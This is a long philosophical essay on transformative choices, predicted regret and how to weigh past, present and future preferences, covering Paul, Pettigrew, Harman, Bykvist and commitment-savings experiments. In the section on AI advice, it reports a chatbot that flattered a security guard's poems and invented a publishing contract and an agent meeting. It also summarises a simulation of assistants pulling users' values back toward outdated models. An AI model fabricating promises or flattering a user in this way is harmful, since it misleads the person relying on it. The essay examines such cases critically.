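Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought before Paul did that such decisions strain the standard theory. Her essay *Opting*, from the mid-1980s, compared decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She repeated the comparison at the start of her better-known 2006 paper, *Big Decisions*. She called the largest personal decisions "opting". Someone who opts knows that her choice will abruptly change her beliefs and utilities, and that she cannot reverse it. Afterwards, the life she rejected remains on her mind, and she may judge the success of her actual life against it. One of Ullmann-Margalit's tentative examples is King Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved.

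Ullmann-Margalit thought that going back might be impossible for reasons other than cost. After the change, someone can wish she were in her old life, but only as she might wish she were someone else, such as a Rothschild, because she is no longer the person who lived it. Similarly, the city could pay to reopen its old benefits office, but if residents' values had changed in the meantime, this would not restore what they had before.

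Opting differs from both converting and drifting. A person who converts feels she has no alternative and comes to condemn her former life. She is unlikely to regret leaving it, so her lack of regret is weak evidence that she was right to leave. A person who drifts does not realise that she is making a life-changing choice. She may later have plenty to regret but be unable to name the moment when she should have chosen differently.

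### Choosing in order to find out

Paul still thinks people can choose rationally in these cases if they ask whether they want to discover who they will become. A traveller in Thailand who has never eaten durian can't tell whether she would enjoy it more than pineapple, but she can decide whether she wants to find out what it tastes like. She can value finding out even if it tastes horrible.

Under this proposal, predicted regret counts for very little. Suppose a woman becomes a parent because she wants to discover what it is like, and later regrets becoming one. She did find out what it is like, so by the standard she used, her regret doesn't show that she made a mistake. A forecast of regret would have counted in her decision only if the regret was about the discovery itself, for example if people like her tended to wish they had never found out.

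Paul's proposal seems too convenient. Pettigrew objects that discovering what parenthood is like and becoming a parent are the same outcome, so redescribing the choice changes nothing. Paul's advice then means ignoring every value except that of a new experience, which seems no better justified than ignoring every value except beauty. Villiger reports a further objection that if the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh moral reasons, it should also be able to outweigh the value of discovery. The proposal also gives little help to someone choosing between two transformative experiences, since both offer a discovery.

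### Putting probabilities on unknown values

Many philosophers think Paul's cases simply involve a lot of uncertainty, which decision theory already knows how to handle. Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, comes to a similar conclusion about choices in which a later event, such as an experience, transforms the chooser. (She treats separately those in which the act of choosing does so.)

Pettigrew gives the example of whether to adopt a child, which he has spent years deciding. He does not know how much he would value being a parent, but he can assign probabilities to several possible values. In his invented figures, 30% of parents value being a parent at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. If he has no reason to think himself unusual and is sure his application would succeed, the expected value of applying is 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8. If remaining childless is worth 0, he should not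 apply.

In this example, 70% of parents are glad to be parents, but the expected value of becoming one is negative because the rest dislike it so much. The share of people who regret a choice is therefore a poor measure of how much better or worse the choice made their lives.

Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that someone can imagine parenthood beforehand. She had partly parental feelings for her much younger sister, and she had loved and watched a close friend's baby. When she had her own child, her love felt much as she had imagined. Harman points out that a woman may not know whether her baby will sleep well, but she can still know what each possibility would be like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) likewise argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that resemblances to familiar experiences can give someone enough partial knowledge to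 estimate a new one's value. Villiger also cites a meta-analysis which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than about familiar ones.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul replies that if Harman knew what parenthood would be like, it wasn't transformative for her, because she had already had the transforming experience. This reply protects Paul's definition but weakens her conclusion, because parenthood will be beyond some people's imagination and not others', and a person may be unable to tell beforehand which is true of her.

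In the other argument, Harman grants that an experience may be impossible to imagine. Suppose many people have opened a mysterious box. They all report a horrible experience unlike anything they had anticipated, and they seem less happy long afterwards. Harman thinks you can know that opening the box would be bad for you without knowing anything specific about what is inside. If everyone instead reported something wonderful and seemed more fulfilled, you could rationally open it.

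Testimony about parenthood is less reliable than testimony about the box. Harman notes that for too long people did not openly discuss how common postpartum depression is, and that parents' love for their children can make them glad of a choice that made their own lives worse. Still, she thinks that asking people why they judge their lives as they do can help reveal this distortion. Your vampire friends are a harder problem, because even if they are completely honest, they judge their lives by vampire preferences.

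### Paul's and Moss's objections

Paul objects that a choice based on testimony would not be authentic, though she doesn't deny that testimony provides information. When you choose between chocolate and strawberry ice cream, you can imagine eating each one and consult your own reaction. A prospective parent who relies on statistics about other parents gives up her own point of view, and Paul warns that "Big Data or Big Morality" would then determine her future. Paul's objection resembles Howard's complaint that decisions based on other people's regret are impersonal.

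Pettigrew answers that he consults the statistics because they are evidence about his own values. He agrees that something is wrong with a person who settles a moral question by copying the majority, but that person isn't trying to find out what he himself thinks. Pettigrew's answer is convincing, within limits. Consulting statistics does not let the chooser see for herself why one life would be better, which is presumably part of what Paul wants, but the decision can still be her own without that insight.

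The philosopher Sarah Moss has a different objection. She holds that a probability gives someone a reason to act only if they know it, and the statistics may not give the chooser that knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, half of the women who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural (an injection for pain relief) do. A woman who might decline one does not know that her own chance is 50%. Parents differ in many ways that might matter, so a prospective parent can rarely rule out belonging to some group with very different results.

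Pettigrew replies that the same worry would apply to a doctor whose treatment cured 98% of trial patients and severely harmed 2%, since her patient might also belong to an unusual group. He thinks a person can be justified in acting on a probability if it takes into account their uncertainty about such groups. In the adoption example, suppose the person choosing considers two possibilities equally likely. People like him may divide as parents in general do, or only 10% of them may value parenthood at −12, while 60% value it at 3 and 30% at 10. The first possibility is worth −0.8 on average and the second 3.6, so his overall estimate is 1.4 and he should apply.

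So the calculation is possible, but a guess about which group he belongs to has reversed its result. Moss may ask too much in requiring knowledge, but she is right to worry about such groups.

### Not knowing whether, and not knowing why

Paul's couple do not know whether they would regret having a child. This weakens the case for counting regret, because any forecast they make would be unreliable. But their present preference is just as poorly founded if they want a child because of how they imagine family life and Paul is right that they cannot imagine it beforehand.

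In Harman's horrible box case, the chooser knows that she would probably regret opening the box but can't grasp why. Not grasping why is much less of an obstacle to counting the regret. Villiger explains that even Paul makes exceptions of this kind. If science shows very accurately that taking heroin makes people's lives worse, someone who has never tried it can refuse it rationally and authentically without imagining what it is like.

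Under Howard's Transparency of Regret Principle, the cause of the regret still matters. People who open the horrible box become less happy, and the chooser presumably already cares about being happy, so their regret counts. It might not count if a box made people famous but also gave them a love of solitude, so that they hated the attention. Someone who has heard only that most people regret opening a box can't tell which kind of box it is, so their regret is weaker evidence for her than if she knew it came from something she already wants to avoid.

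### Adopting technology that changes its users

Paul discussed technology and social media with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin in *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology. In its summary, the Center asks whether people deciding how to use social media should give priority to their present preferences or to those they will have as users. It says technology transforms what people want, individually and collectively, and asks what informed consent could mean when a product changes the preferences behind that consent. The Center suggests choosing whatever path "allows the game to continue", or whichever takes more interests into account. But anyone following the second suggestion must still decide whether to measure those interests before or after the technology changes them.

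*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) applies Paul's and Ullmann-Margalit's ideas to AI advice. In one case, a security guard in China who wrote poems spent months talking to a chatbot. It praised his work, promised him a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and named a place where he could meet an agent to sign it. He prepared carefully for the meeting, but the chatbot had made everything up. In another case, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree used to lead to.

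Ji worries that AI systems can present a future as settled by giving it a score or a probability, even though the person cannot yet know what living it will mean to her. She may then convert or drift while believing that she opted. The guard's case is weak evidence for this, since he was misled about ordinary facts and an honest chatbot could have corrected him. The student's case is closer to Ji's concern. Ji wants AI systems to make clear what they cannot determine and which values their advice assumes. Institutions should, in Ji's view, keep records of those assumptions and give people a way to reverse course when the advice fails. These proposals are compatible with Pettigrew's method, as long as nobody mistakes an estimate of how much a person will value a life for an understanding of what it will be like.

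An AI system could also make the opposite mistake and shield people from change. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind cite Paul in arguing that anchoring people to their current values may prevent the transformative experiences through which values often change. They simulate a population in which everyone has an AI assistant. Each person's values shift partly at random, and partly towards her neighbours' values and those that suit current social conditions. They also shift towards the assistant's model of her, which it builds from her past values. If her values have moved from 0.2 to 0.6 on some scale while the model has stayed at 0.2, an assistant with an influence of 0.5 would, by itself, pull her halfway back, to 0.4. When the pull is strong and the model adapts slowly, people's values can fail to keep up with changing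 conditions.

The simulation shows what would follow if assistants had this effect, but not how strong the effect is in real assistants. It also specifies in advance which values suit each set of conditions, and nobody facing a transformative choice has such a standard. The paper's general point doesn't depend on these details. An assistant that steered its user away from everything her present values might not endorse could spare her some regrets, but also keep her from experiences she would have been glad to have.

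### Can a society have a transformative experience?

Each resident experiences living with the city's AI service, but the city presumably experiences nothing, so Paul's epistemic condition can apply to residents but not to the city. Her personal condition is easier to extend to a society, because the values that most of its members share can change. A society could then go through a transformative experience in a looser sense, if many of its members had experiences they could not have imagined and its shared values changed as a result.

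People can undergo such a change without opting for it. Ullmann-Margalit set aside decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that many transformative experiences are not chosen at all. They point out that Lucy Westenra in *Dracula* becomes a vampire because one attacks her. Residents who opposed the AI service would not have chosen to be changed by it either, and many who supported it would have been thinking about quicker payments, not about how it might change them. Carel and Kidd add that mundane experiences can accumulate until they transform a person. A city's values might likewise change over years of routine contact with the service, without any single decision that anyone later regrets.

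Paul's objection about authenticity and Howard's complaint about impersonal decisions have little force against a council. Moss's objection applies as much to a council as to a parent or a doctor. Other cities may differ from this one in ways that matter, and the first society to adopt a new technology cannot consult others that have used it. Trying the service in one district would let the council ask some people who had lived with it. But if the experience changed their values, they would judge the service by preferences that the rest of the city did not yet share, as the friends who have become vampires do in Paul's example.

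## How much weight should past, present and future preferences get?

In Paul's vampire example, people judge becoming a vampire by their human preferences beforehand and by their vampire preferences afterwards. Someone who can foresee both judgements has to decide how much each should count. The simplest answer is to count only the preferences she has when she chooses.

### The case for present preferences alone

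In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer (2020) imagines a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock along a cliff edge without a rope. If he falls, he may be disabled and curse his younger self for the rest of his life. He knows this and doesn't care. Does he have any reason to be more careful?

Many philosophers, including Bernard Williams and Sharon Street, think that people's reasons for acting come from what they want or care about at the time, a view Shemmer calls currentism. On this view, the hiker has a reason to be careful only if he now cares about something that a fall would spoil. Predicted regret likewise counts only through what the chooser already cares about, as under Howard's Transparency of Regret Principle.

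Thomas Nagel argued against this kind of view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). If you are going to be in Italy in six weeks, you will have a reason to speak Italian then, so you have a reason to start learning it now, whatever you feel like doing today. Nagel thought that someone who denies this fails to see the present as one time among others in a single life. Derek Parfit argued that someone who does not care today about being in agony next year still has a reason to prevent it, and he concluded that reasons don't come from wants at all.

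David Sobel, whose position Shemmer discusses, agrees with Parfit about agony but still thinks that reasons come from wants. He adds a principle that if a person will have a reason to get something later, she has a reason now to help bring it about, because the later wants will also be hers. Shemmer replies that your birthday in ten years' time will also be yours, but that is no reason to celebrate it today. Sobel's principle also leaves open whether agony in sixty years should count as much as agony next year. The principle is less convincing when applied to someone who expects to lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to getting rich. He sees nothing wrong with such a life, but it doesn't attract him, and the principle still implies that he has a reason to start working towards it now.

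The examples of agony and wealth seem to call for different answers. Agony is awful for almost anyone, whatever else they value, so a person can recognise today what will be bad about it. The future money-lover's reasons, however, depend on values that his present self does not share. Nagel and Parfit make a strong case that foreseen suffering matters now, but it is harder to extend that case to the frustration of values a person does not yet hold.

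Street replies to Parfit that nearly everyone does care about avoiding future agony, and that we find it hard to imagine someone who truly doesn't. Shemmer, himself a currentist, thinks this overlooks the fact that people often believe they should look after their future health even when they would much rather not. He suggests that temptation, fear and social pressure can mislead people about what they care about now, so they can have good reason to adopt a policy of treating future reasons as present ones. In his example, 20-year-old Ilya is about to drive friends on a two-week trip. He expects them to urge him to speed, and knows that under pressure he will underrate how much his own safety matters to him. He therefore decides to treat future pain as an important reason and to give less weight to any doubts about this policy that he has during the trip. Shemmer compares the policy to a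 constitution, which a large enough majority can still amend.

This is a good account of temptation, but Ilya's policy protects only what he already cares about. It does little for the resident who will come to want a human caseworker for its own sake, unless he already cares whether his later wants are satisfied. Most people probably care about this somewhat, but currentism gives them no way to work out how much they ought to care.

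### Three ways to avoid weighing selves against each other

A currentist could object to Pettigrew that a person's present utilities already include however much she cares about her later values, so nothing is left to work out. Pettigrew replies by distinguishing what a person values at a given time from the utilities she should use to decide. The question is how to get from all the values she has over her life to a single set of utilities for a decision. He rejects three answers before giving his own.

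Perhaps people's basic values never change. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes someone who prefers rollercoasters to steam trains at twenty and the reverse at ninety. He may have wanted physical pleasure all along, while changes in his body altered which ride gave it to him. If a pension scheme offers him, at twenty, a cheap theme park trip for his ninetieth year, he should turn it down, however much he would enjoy the trip at twenty.

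Pettigrew accepts this account of rollercoasters but not of parenthood or careers, where it is hard to find anything the person wants throughout. The best candidate is "getting whatever I want at the time", but adding up how far each moment satisfies that want gives odd results. Pettigrew imagines Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel while she is writing it but stops caring once it is finished. She never has what she wants while she wants it, but it would surely be rational for her to write the book. By the same method, people should also adopt any new values that were easier to satisfy, however little they thought of those values beforehand.

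Another approach uses people's preferences about their own preferences to decide which ones should count. Someone who watches reality television may wish he preferred Handel, and that wish could favor the taste for Handel. However, a person who becomes a parent may come to both prefer family life and approve of preferring it, so that both levels change together. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the higher level should take priority, since a man who is ashamed of his tastes could resolve the conflict by giving up the shame.

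On the third approach, people's values are beliefs about what is objectively valuable. Pettigrew's example is Effie, who is 20 and wondering whether to join the army. Suppose she thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, so she values it at 5. By 30 she will be 90% confident in one of those figures, and will value it at either 8.2 or 1.8. She can't tell which, and the average is 5, so the forecast gives her no reason to change her valuation today. Her future values count only as evidence, like those of Arntzenius's better-informed friend.

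Pettigrew objects that this requires far too many objective facts. There would have to be a correct answer to whether studying physics is better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much. Many people who believe in some objective values would hesitate to go that far.

### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew thinks differences in values raise a problem of fairness that differences in belief do not. Suppose you are choosing for a group whose members want the same things but believe different things. If you consider everyone's evidence and then act on your own best judgement, nobody can fairly complain, because you were all trying to get at the truth. But if the members want different things and you act on your own wants, they can fairly complain that you ignored theirs. Pettigrew thinks a person's selves are like this second group. *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*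 (Pettigrew, 2023) compares a person to a university department whose members take turns as head. The current head may favour her own projects somewhat, but she also has obligations to her colleagues.

His rule is to choose the act with the highest expected aggregate utility, where aggregate utility is a weighted average of the values that a person's selves give to an outcome. In symbols, the value of an act *a* is

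V(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s*, if *a*) × [α₁U₁(*a*, *s*) + α₂U₂(*a*, *s*) + … + αₙUₙ(*a*, *s*)].

Each *s* is a way things might go, including how the person's values would develop. P is the probability she now gives to *s* if she does *a*. U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities her successive selves in *s* give to that outcome, and α₁ to αₙ are their weights, which add up to 1 and can vary with *s*. If all the weight goes to the present self, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility theory as a currentist would apply it.

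Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Conservation work suits her present values. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, but she knows that recruits tend to take on the values of the force, and that she would probably come to like the conformity it demands. Here are some illustrative utilities:

| | Her present self | Her later self in that job |
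|---|---|---|
| Conservation work | 10 | 10 |
| Police work | 4 | 11 |

If we ignore her past selves and let *w* be the weight of her later self as a police officer, conservation work is worth 10 whatever *w* is. Police work is worth 4 × (1 − *w*) + 11 × *w*, or 4 + 7*w*. This is more than 10 only if *w* is more than 6/7, or about 0.86, so her later self would have to count about six times as much as her present self. The threshold is this high because police work would suit her later values only slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones. In one of Pettigrew's own versions, the utilities are 2 and 18 for police work and 6 for conservation, and the threshold is 1/4.

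The same method works when approval will fall. Suppose the resident who will come to want a human caseworker now rates the AI service at 8 and the old office at 6. After ten years with the service he would rate it at 3, but if the office stayed he would still rate it at 6. If his later self has weight *w*, the service is worth 8 − 5*w*, so it wins only if *w* is below 0.4. Now suppose instead that after ten years with the service he would rate it at 7 and the office at 9. He would wish the city had kept the office. But the service would be worth between 7 and 8 on any weights, and the office only 6, since that is how he would rate it if it stayed. The rule therefore favours the service despite his regret, as in Pettigrew's example of the two novels.

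Pettigrew admits that the rule can give different answers depending on how finely a person describes the outcomes. For example, it may give one answer if the outcome is "I adopt a child" and another if adopting a shy child and adopting an outgoing one are listed separately. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves would care about, but this is hard for someone who does not yet know what she will come to care about.

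### Comparing one self's utilities with another's

The threshold of 6/7 holds only if Aneri's 11 as a police officer is on the same scale as her 10 today. But utilities have no natural unit or zero point. We could double all the numbers for her later self and they would describe that self's preferences equally well, but police work would then be worth 22 to her and the threshold would fall to 1/3.

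One way to fix the scale is to give everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Pettigrew objects that a man would then get more utility from lemon ice cream each time he imagined a worse torture, even if his tastes hadn't changed. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that we imagine ourselves in other people's positions and ask which we would prefer. This might work for selves who are fairly alike, but if Paul is right, it fails for selves who differ greatly, and those are the cases that prompted the question.

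Pettigrew's own solution is to compare differences in value. Aneri might judge that the value she places on life as a police officer will rise by as much as the gap, on her present values, between two outcomes she knows well. Two suitable comparisons would fix both the unit and the zero. This seems possible in principle, but the later Aneri, who remembers her old values, is best placed to make the comparisons, while the earlier Aneri has to make the decision. The earlier Aneri could ask serving officers how much their own values changed, though she would be relying on their memories.

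### Debts to past selves

Parfit wrote that when he was young, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did later lose the desire. Did he still have a reason to write poems? The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for anyone to decide what to do partly based on what they wanted ten years ago, and many people would agree.

Pettigrew thinks past preferences sometimes count. His example is Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music, giving up time with friends to practise and to study for a qualification that would support her. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and became fascinated by particle physics. Now she has offers to join a band and to study physics, and she owes the physics offer to work her earlier selves did for the sake of music.

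Pettigrew compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother took hard manual jobs to pay for the family's education and put her own interests aside to teach Roshni. Roshni leans slightly against going to university, but knows that her grandmother wanted her to go. She could reasonably let this tip the balance. Pettigrew proposes that people who have justly benefited from certain kinds of sacrifice must give some weight to the preferences of those who made them. A bigger sacrifice calls for more weight, and the obligation is stronger if the beneficiary sought the benefit. On this principle, Parfit's old ambition to be a poet would bind him only if he had made sacrifices when he was young that benefited him later as a philosopher.

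The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to principles like this one by arguing that you cannot throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew answers that an obligation can exist even if nobody may enforce it, and that we have many obligations we never agreed to, such as helping a drowning child.

A more troubling difference is that Roshni's grandmother never stopped wanting her to go to university, whereas Blandine gave up music herself, so it is unclear whom she wronged. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's earlier selves never changed their minds either, but ceased to exist with their values intact, as the grandmother did. This reply depends on treating a person's past and present selves almost as separate people. Someone who thinks of Blandine as one woman who changed her mind can accept that Roshni has an obligation to her grandmother but deny that Blandine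 has one to her earlier selves.

### Discounting distant selves

People usually want good things soon and bad things later. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates compares this to an optical illusion in which near things look bigger than distant ones. Some of this preference is sensible caution, since a person may not live to enjoy a later reward, but caution can't explain most of it. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who values every block of chocolate equally and is indifferent between one block today and two in a week. If the reason is fear of dying first, he must think he has a 50% chance of dying that week.

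Parfit offered a better defence. A person shares many memories, beliefs and intentions with the self she will be next month, and far fewer with the self she will be in thirty years. Parfit called this overlap psychological connectedness, and thought people could reasonably care less about selves they are less connected to, much as they care less about a stranger than about a close friend. Pettigrew adds that shared values are also a form of connection. Other things being equal, the further the values of Aneri's later self as a police officer are from her own, the less weight she should give that self. Only the values that bear on her choice of career count here.

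Weighting a later self's preferences by how connected that self is to the present one makes predicted regret count least when a person's values will change most. The later self's claim weakens as its values change, even though a larger change may give it more to complain about. Discounting regret this way is plausible for someone who expects to become greedy or callous, but less plausible for a callous person who expects to become kind. Connectedness is also a poor guide for a council, which should treat residents impartially rather than favour those who share its present outlook.

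### Can other people exploit shifting weights?

Arif Ahmed objects that anyone who discounts by connectedness can be exploited. Some memories, such as that of scratching your nose, fade within minutes, while others last for years, so connectedness falls quickly at first and then slowly. Hyperbolic discounting is a well-known pattern of this kind. For example, you might give tomorrow's self a weight of 0.5 compared with today's, the self in ten days 0.2, and the self in eleven days 0.19.

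You have a voucher for three blocks of chocolate in ten days, and a trader offers to exchange it, for a small fee, for four blocks in eleven days. Today the three blocks are worth 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to you and the four are worth 4 × 0.19 = 0.76, so you pay. Ten days later, the three blocks are available immediately and worth 3, while the four are a day away and worth 4 × 0.5 = 2, so you pay another fee to switch back. You now have your original voucher and less money, like Arntzenius's customer who keeps changing her drink order. Ahmed concludes that discounting in this way is irrational.

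The objection is also a problem for Pettigrew's rule. If Aneri always gives her present self extra weight, her weights will shift as she gets older and she may reverse her decisions. She could avoid this by fixing the weights for life, but Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to do this is to weight every self equally. She would then have to give her views at seventy as much weight today as her present views, and might feel that her decisions were hardly her own.

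He accepts that people with shifting weights are exploitable but denies that this makes them irrational, because having a disposition that would do badly in one unlikely situation is not the same as making a bad choice. Paying both fees is a bad result, but few people will ever meet a trader who makes exactly those two offers. No other set of preferences would guarantee better results whatever choices came up.

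This reply is persuasive when the offers come by chance, but weaker when someone profits from making them. A company that sells annual gym memberships in January can predict how its customers' priorities will shift by March and set its cancellation fees accordingly. Its customers needn't be irrational, but they have a practical reason to keep their weights steadier than Pettigrew requires.

### When the choice creates the preferences

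Equal weights have another drawback, which Pettigrew calls the Stoic objection. In one example, someone living under an oppressive government can either campaign for reform or learn to love the system. Her past and present selves rate life under the system at 2. Campaigning would improve society, and all her selves would rate life there at 4. If she learns to love the system, nothing else will change, but her later self will rate life at 9. If one past, one present and one future self count equally, learning to love the system scores (2 + 2 + 9) ÷ 3, or about 4.3, which beats the 4 for reform.

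Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He considers giving no weight to values it would be wrong to hold, but that would not help in milder cases, where we would say only that someone had sold out. This problem is one of his main reasons for giving more weight to selves whose values are close to the present self's. If the later self's weight fell from a third to a quarter, giving in would be worth 3.75 and she should campaign.

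Bykvist (2006) gives a different answer in *Prudence for Changing Selves*. He imagines someone who will wish she were single if she marries, and will wish she were married if she stays single. Bykvist thinks she should compare how she would feel about each life while leading it, and ignore how she would feel about the life she didn't choose. So if she would rate her own life higher married than single, she should marry, even though she will regret it. Pettigrew applied the same standard to the two novels.

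Bykvist's approach needs no special allowance for what the present self thinks of lives it hasn't yet led. Applied to Aneri, it seems to favour the police by 11 to 10, because her present rating of 4 is only an opinion about a life she isn't leading. But the approach is vulnerable to a strong form of the Stoic objection. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson, in which a man devoted to his wife, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking is offered a pill that would instantly replace all his desires. If the new desires were easier to satisfy, he would feel better about his life after taking it. Most people in his position would refuse the pill, and their refusal wouldn't be due to a miscalculation.

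Bykvist could answer that he is asking only what is prudent, meaning what is best for the person himself. The pill might be good for the man even if he has other reasons to refuse it, such as loyalty to his wife. That answer is reasonable, but then prudence alone does not determine what the man should do, and he still has to decide how much his present attachments count against his later contentment.

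### How far the theory fixes the weights

Pettigrew gives people several things to consider in setting their weights, but no formula for combining them, and small differences can reverse the result. Suppose Aneri is 22, expects to work for 40 years, and counts one self for each year. If she includes the ten selves since she was 12, all of whom shared her present values, her future selves get 40 of 51 equal shares of the weight, or about 0.78. That is below the threshold of 0.86, so she should choose conservation. If she ignores her past, they get 40 of 41 shares, or about 0.98, and she should join the police. If she ignores her past and also gives each future year 10% less weight than the year before, their share is about 0.90 and she should still join. If she gives each year 20% less, their share is about 0.80 and she should choose conservation.

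Pettigrew's theory doesn't settle whether Aneri should use 10% or 20%. He might say that it shouldn't, since reasonable people differ in how much they identify with their past and future selves. But then Aneri has to decide how much her later approval matters before she can apply the rule.

The rule is more useful for finding out when the weights make no difference. If Aneri would come to rate police work at only 9, conservation would be the better choice on any weights, and she would not need to decide how much her later self should count. If she would come to rate it at 11, the choice depends on whether her later self deserves more than 6/7 of the weight, which she may find easier to judge than an exact figure.

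## When may a present preference bind a later one?

Someone who foresees that her preferences will change can act now to make it difficult or impossible to follow the later ones. Economists call this precommitment. Their standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens although their song lured sailors to their deaths. He told his crew to tie him to the mast, and to tighten the ropes if he begged them to let him go. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956), which presented the first formal theory of precommitment, opens by quoting these orders.

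### Plans that fail because time has passed

Strotz wanted to explain why a person might abandon a plan when everything has turned out as she expected. He distinguished two reasons she might look forward to champagne on 26 September. One is that 26 September is her birthday, which is as good a reason in March as in August. The other is how soon she will have the champagne, which gives it more weight in her decisions as the date approaches.

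This growth does no harm if each extra year of delay reduces a pleasure's weight by the same proportion. Suppose a man discounts by 10% a year. In both 1956 and 1957, he gives 1958 nine-tenths of the weight he gives 1957, so he will keep to the plan he made in 1956 for dividing his money between the two later years. Strotz proved that only this pattern guarantees that people stick to their plans. Any other pattern makes preferences time-inconsistent, meaning that they can lead someone to abandon a plan merely because time has passed.

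In 1997 the economist David Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used a simple model of such preferences, which Phelps and Pollak had devised to describe how one generation weighs the interests of the next. If u₀ is the utility a person gets today, and u₁, u₂ and so on are what she will get on later days, a plan is worth

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

Here δ is an ordinary discount for each day of delay. The extra factor β, which is less than 1, applies equally to everything that happens after today.

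Suppose β is 0.5 and there is no other discounting, so δ is 1. A woman can have 6 units of utility on day 10 or 10 units on day 11. On day 0 both are in the future, so they are worth 3 and 5 to her, and she plans to wait. On day 10 the 6 units are immediate and worth the full 6, while the 10 units are still worth only 5, so she takes the 6.

A naive chooser doesn't foresee this, so on day 0 she expects to wait and sees no reason to give anything up for help. A sophisticated chooser knows what she will do on day 10. On day 0 she values waiting 2 units of utility more than giving in, so she would give up almost 2 units that day to have the earlier option removed. Laibson's consumers are sophisticated, whereas those in an earlier model by George Akerlof are naive.

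If she can't remove the option, she can choose the best plan that she will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. Pettigrew describes someone who would like to spend five minutes on social media, but would rather stay off it than spend half an hour there. He knows that once he logs on, he will want to stay for half an hour. If he plans consistently, he won't log on. He avoids the half-hour but also misses the five minutes he wanted most, which he could have had, for a small cost, by installing an app that logs him off after five minutes.

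Some philosophers think he doesn't need an app, because a rational person can resolve to log off and then do it. Pettigrew objects that if rationality required people to keep every resolution, someone who made a plan for his whole life could never act on a new preference. A powerful enough app would create the same problem, because it could enforce anything its user wanted when he installed it.

### How well people bind themselves

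Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. Laibson pointed out that at the end of 1994, over two-thirds of American households' $28.5 trillion in domestic assets was in forms that are hard to turn into cash quickly, such as pensions and houses. But people also buy houses to live in, so the figure is poor evidence of how many want to bind themselves, and field experiments are better.

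*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports an experiment in which John and a bank in the southern Philippines offered a new savings account to 423 people in low-income areas, nearly all of them women. Those who opened one had to make regular deposits, usually weekly, towards a goal such as school fees. They also chose a penalty of at least 150 or 250 pesos, depending on the goal, which would go to charity if they fell three deposits behind. Of the 423, 114 (27%) opened an account. By their goal dates, about four months later on average, people offered the account had saved an average of 429 pesos (about $10) more than a control group, whose members had saved an average of 27 pesos.

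These averages hide a sharp split between the 51 of 114 savers who completed their plans and the 63 (55%) who defaulted. Penalties came to roughly a day's wage, and 31 of the defaulters lost everything they had paid in. Bad luck cannot explain most of the defaults, because 35 people (31% of savers) stopped right after the opening deposit, while the survey suggests that illness, job loss and other emergencies occurred at a rate of only about 3% a week.

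John thinks many savers chose penalties that were too small, since 80% picked the minimum. This could happen in the earlier example if the woman believes her β is 0.55 when it is really 0.5. She expects the 10 units to be worth 5.5 to her on day 10, so she thinks a penalty of 0.6 for taking the 6 units, which would leave her with 5.4, will make her wait. But on day 10 the 10 units are worth only 5 to her, so she takes the 6, pays the penalty and ends up with less than if she had never bound herself.

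The survey gives this explanation some support. People whose answers showed such reversals, but who said they felt little temptation, were more likely to open an account and then default. Family conflict may also have contributed, since defaults were more common among savers with little say over household money.

When savers were later offered the account again, 71% of defaulters declined, as did 35% of those who had completed their plans. These refusals give some idea of how many people regretted signing up, but they do not prove regret, because some successful savers may not have needed the account a second time.

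Other devices have produced similar results. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank an account that restricted withdrawals, and 202 (28%) opened one. John reports that the account raised savings by 81% on average, but that half of those who opened it made no further deposit. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account whose balance would go to charity if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11% accepted, but the offer made smokers 3 percentage points more likely to pass, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, reports that 66% of the smokers who signed up failed to quit, and that frequent contact with deposit collectors may explain some of the benefit.

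Signing a commitment contract does not show that a person has foreseen a lapse. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people, in which about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted a contract to go less often. Making people more aware of their time inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts, and Carrera and colleagues estimated that offering the contracts left people worse off overall. A person's wish to be bound is therefore fairly weak evidence that binding will help her, even by her own present standards.

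### Lapses and changes of values

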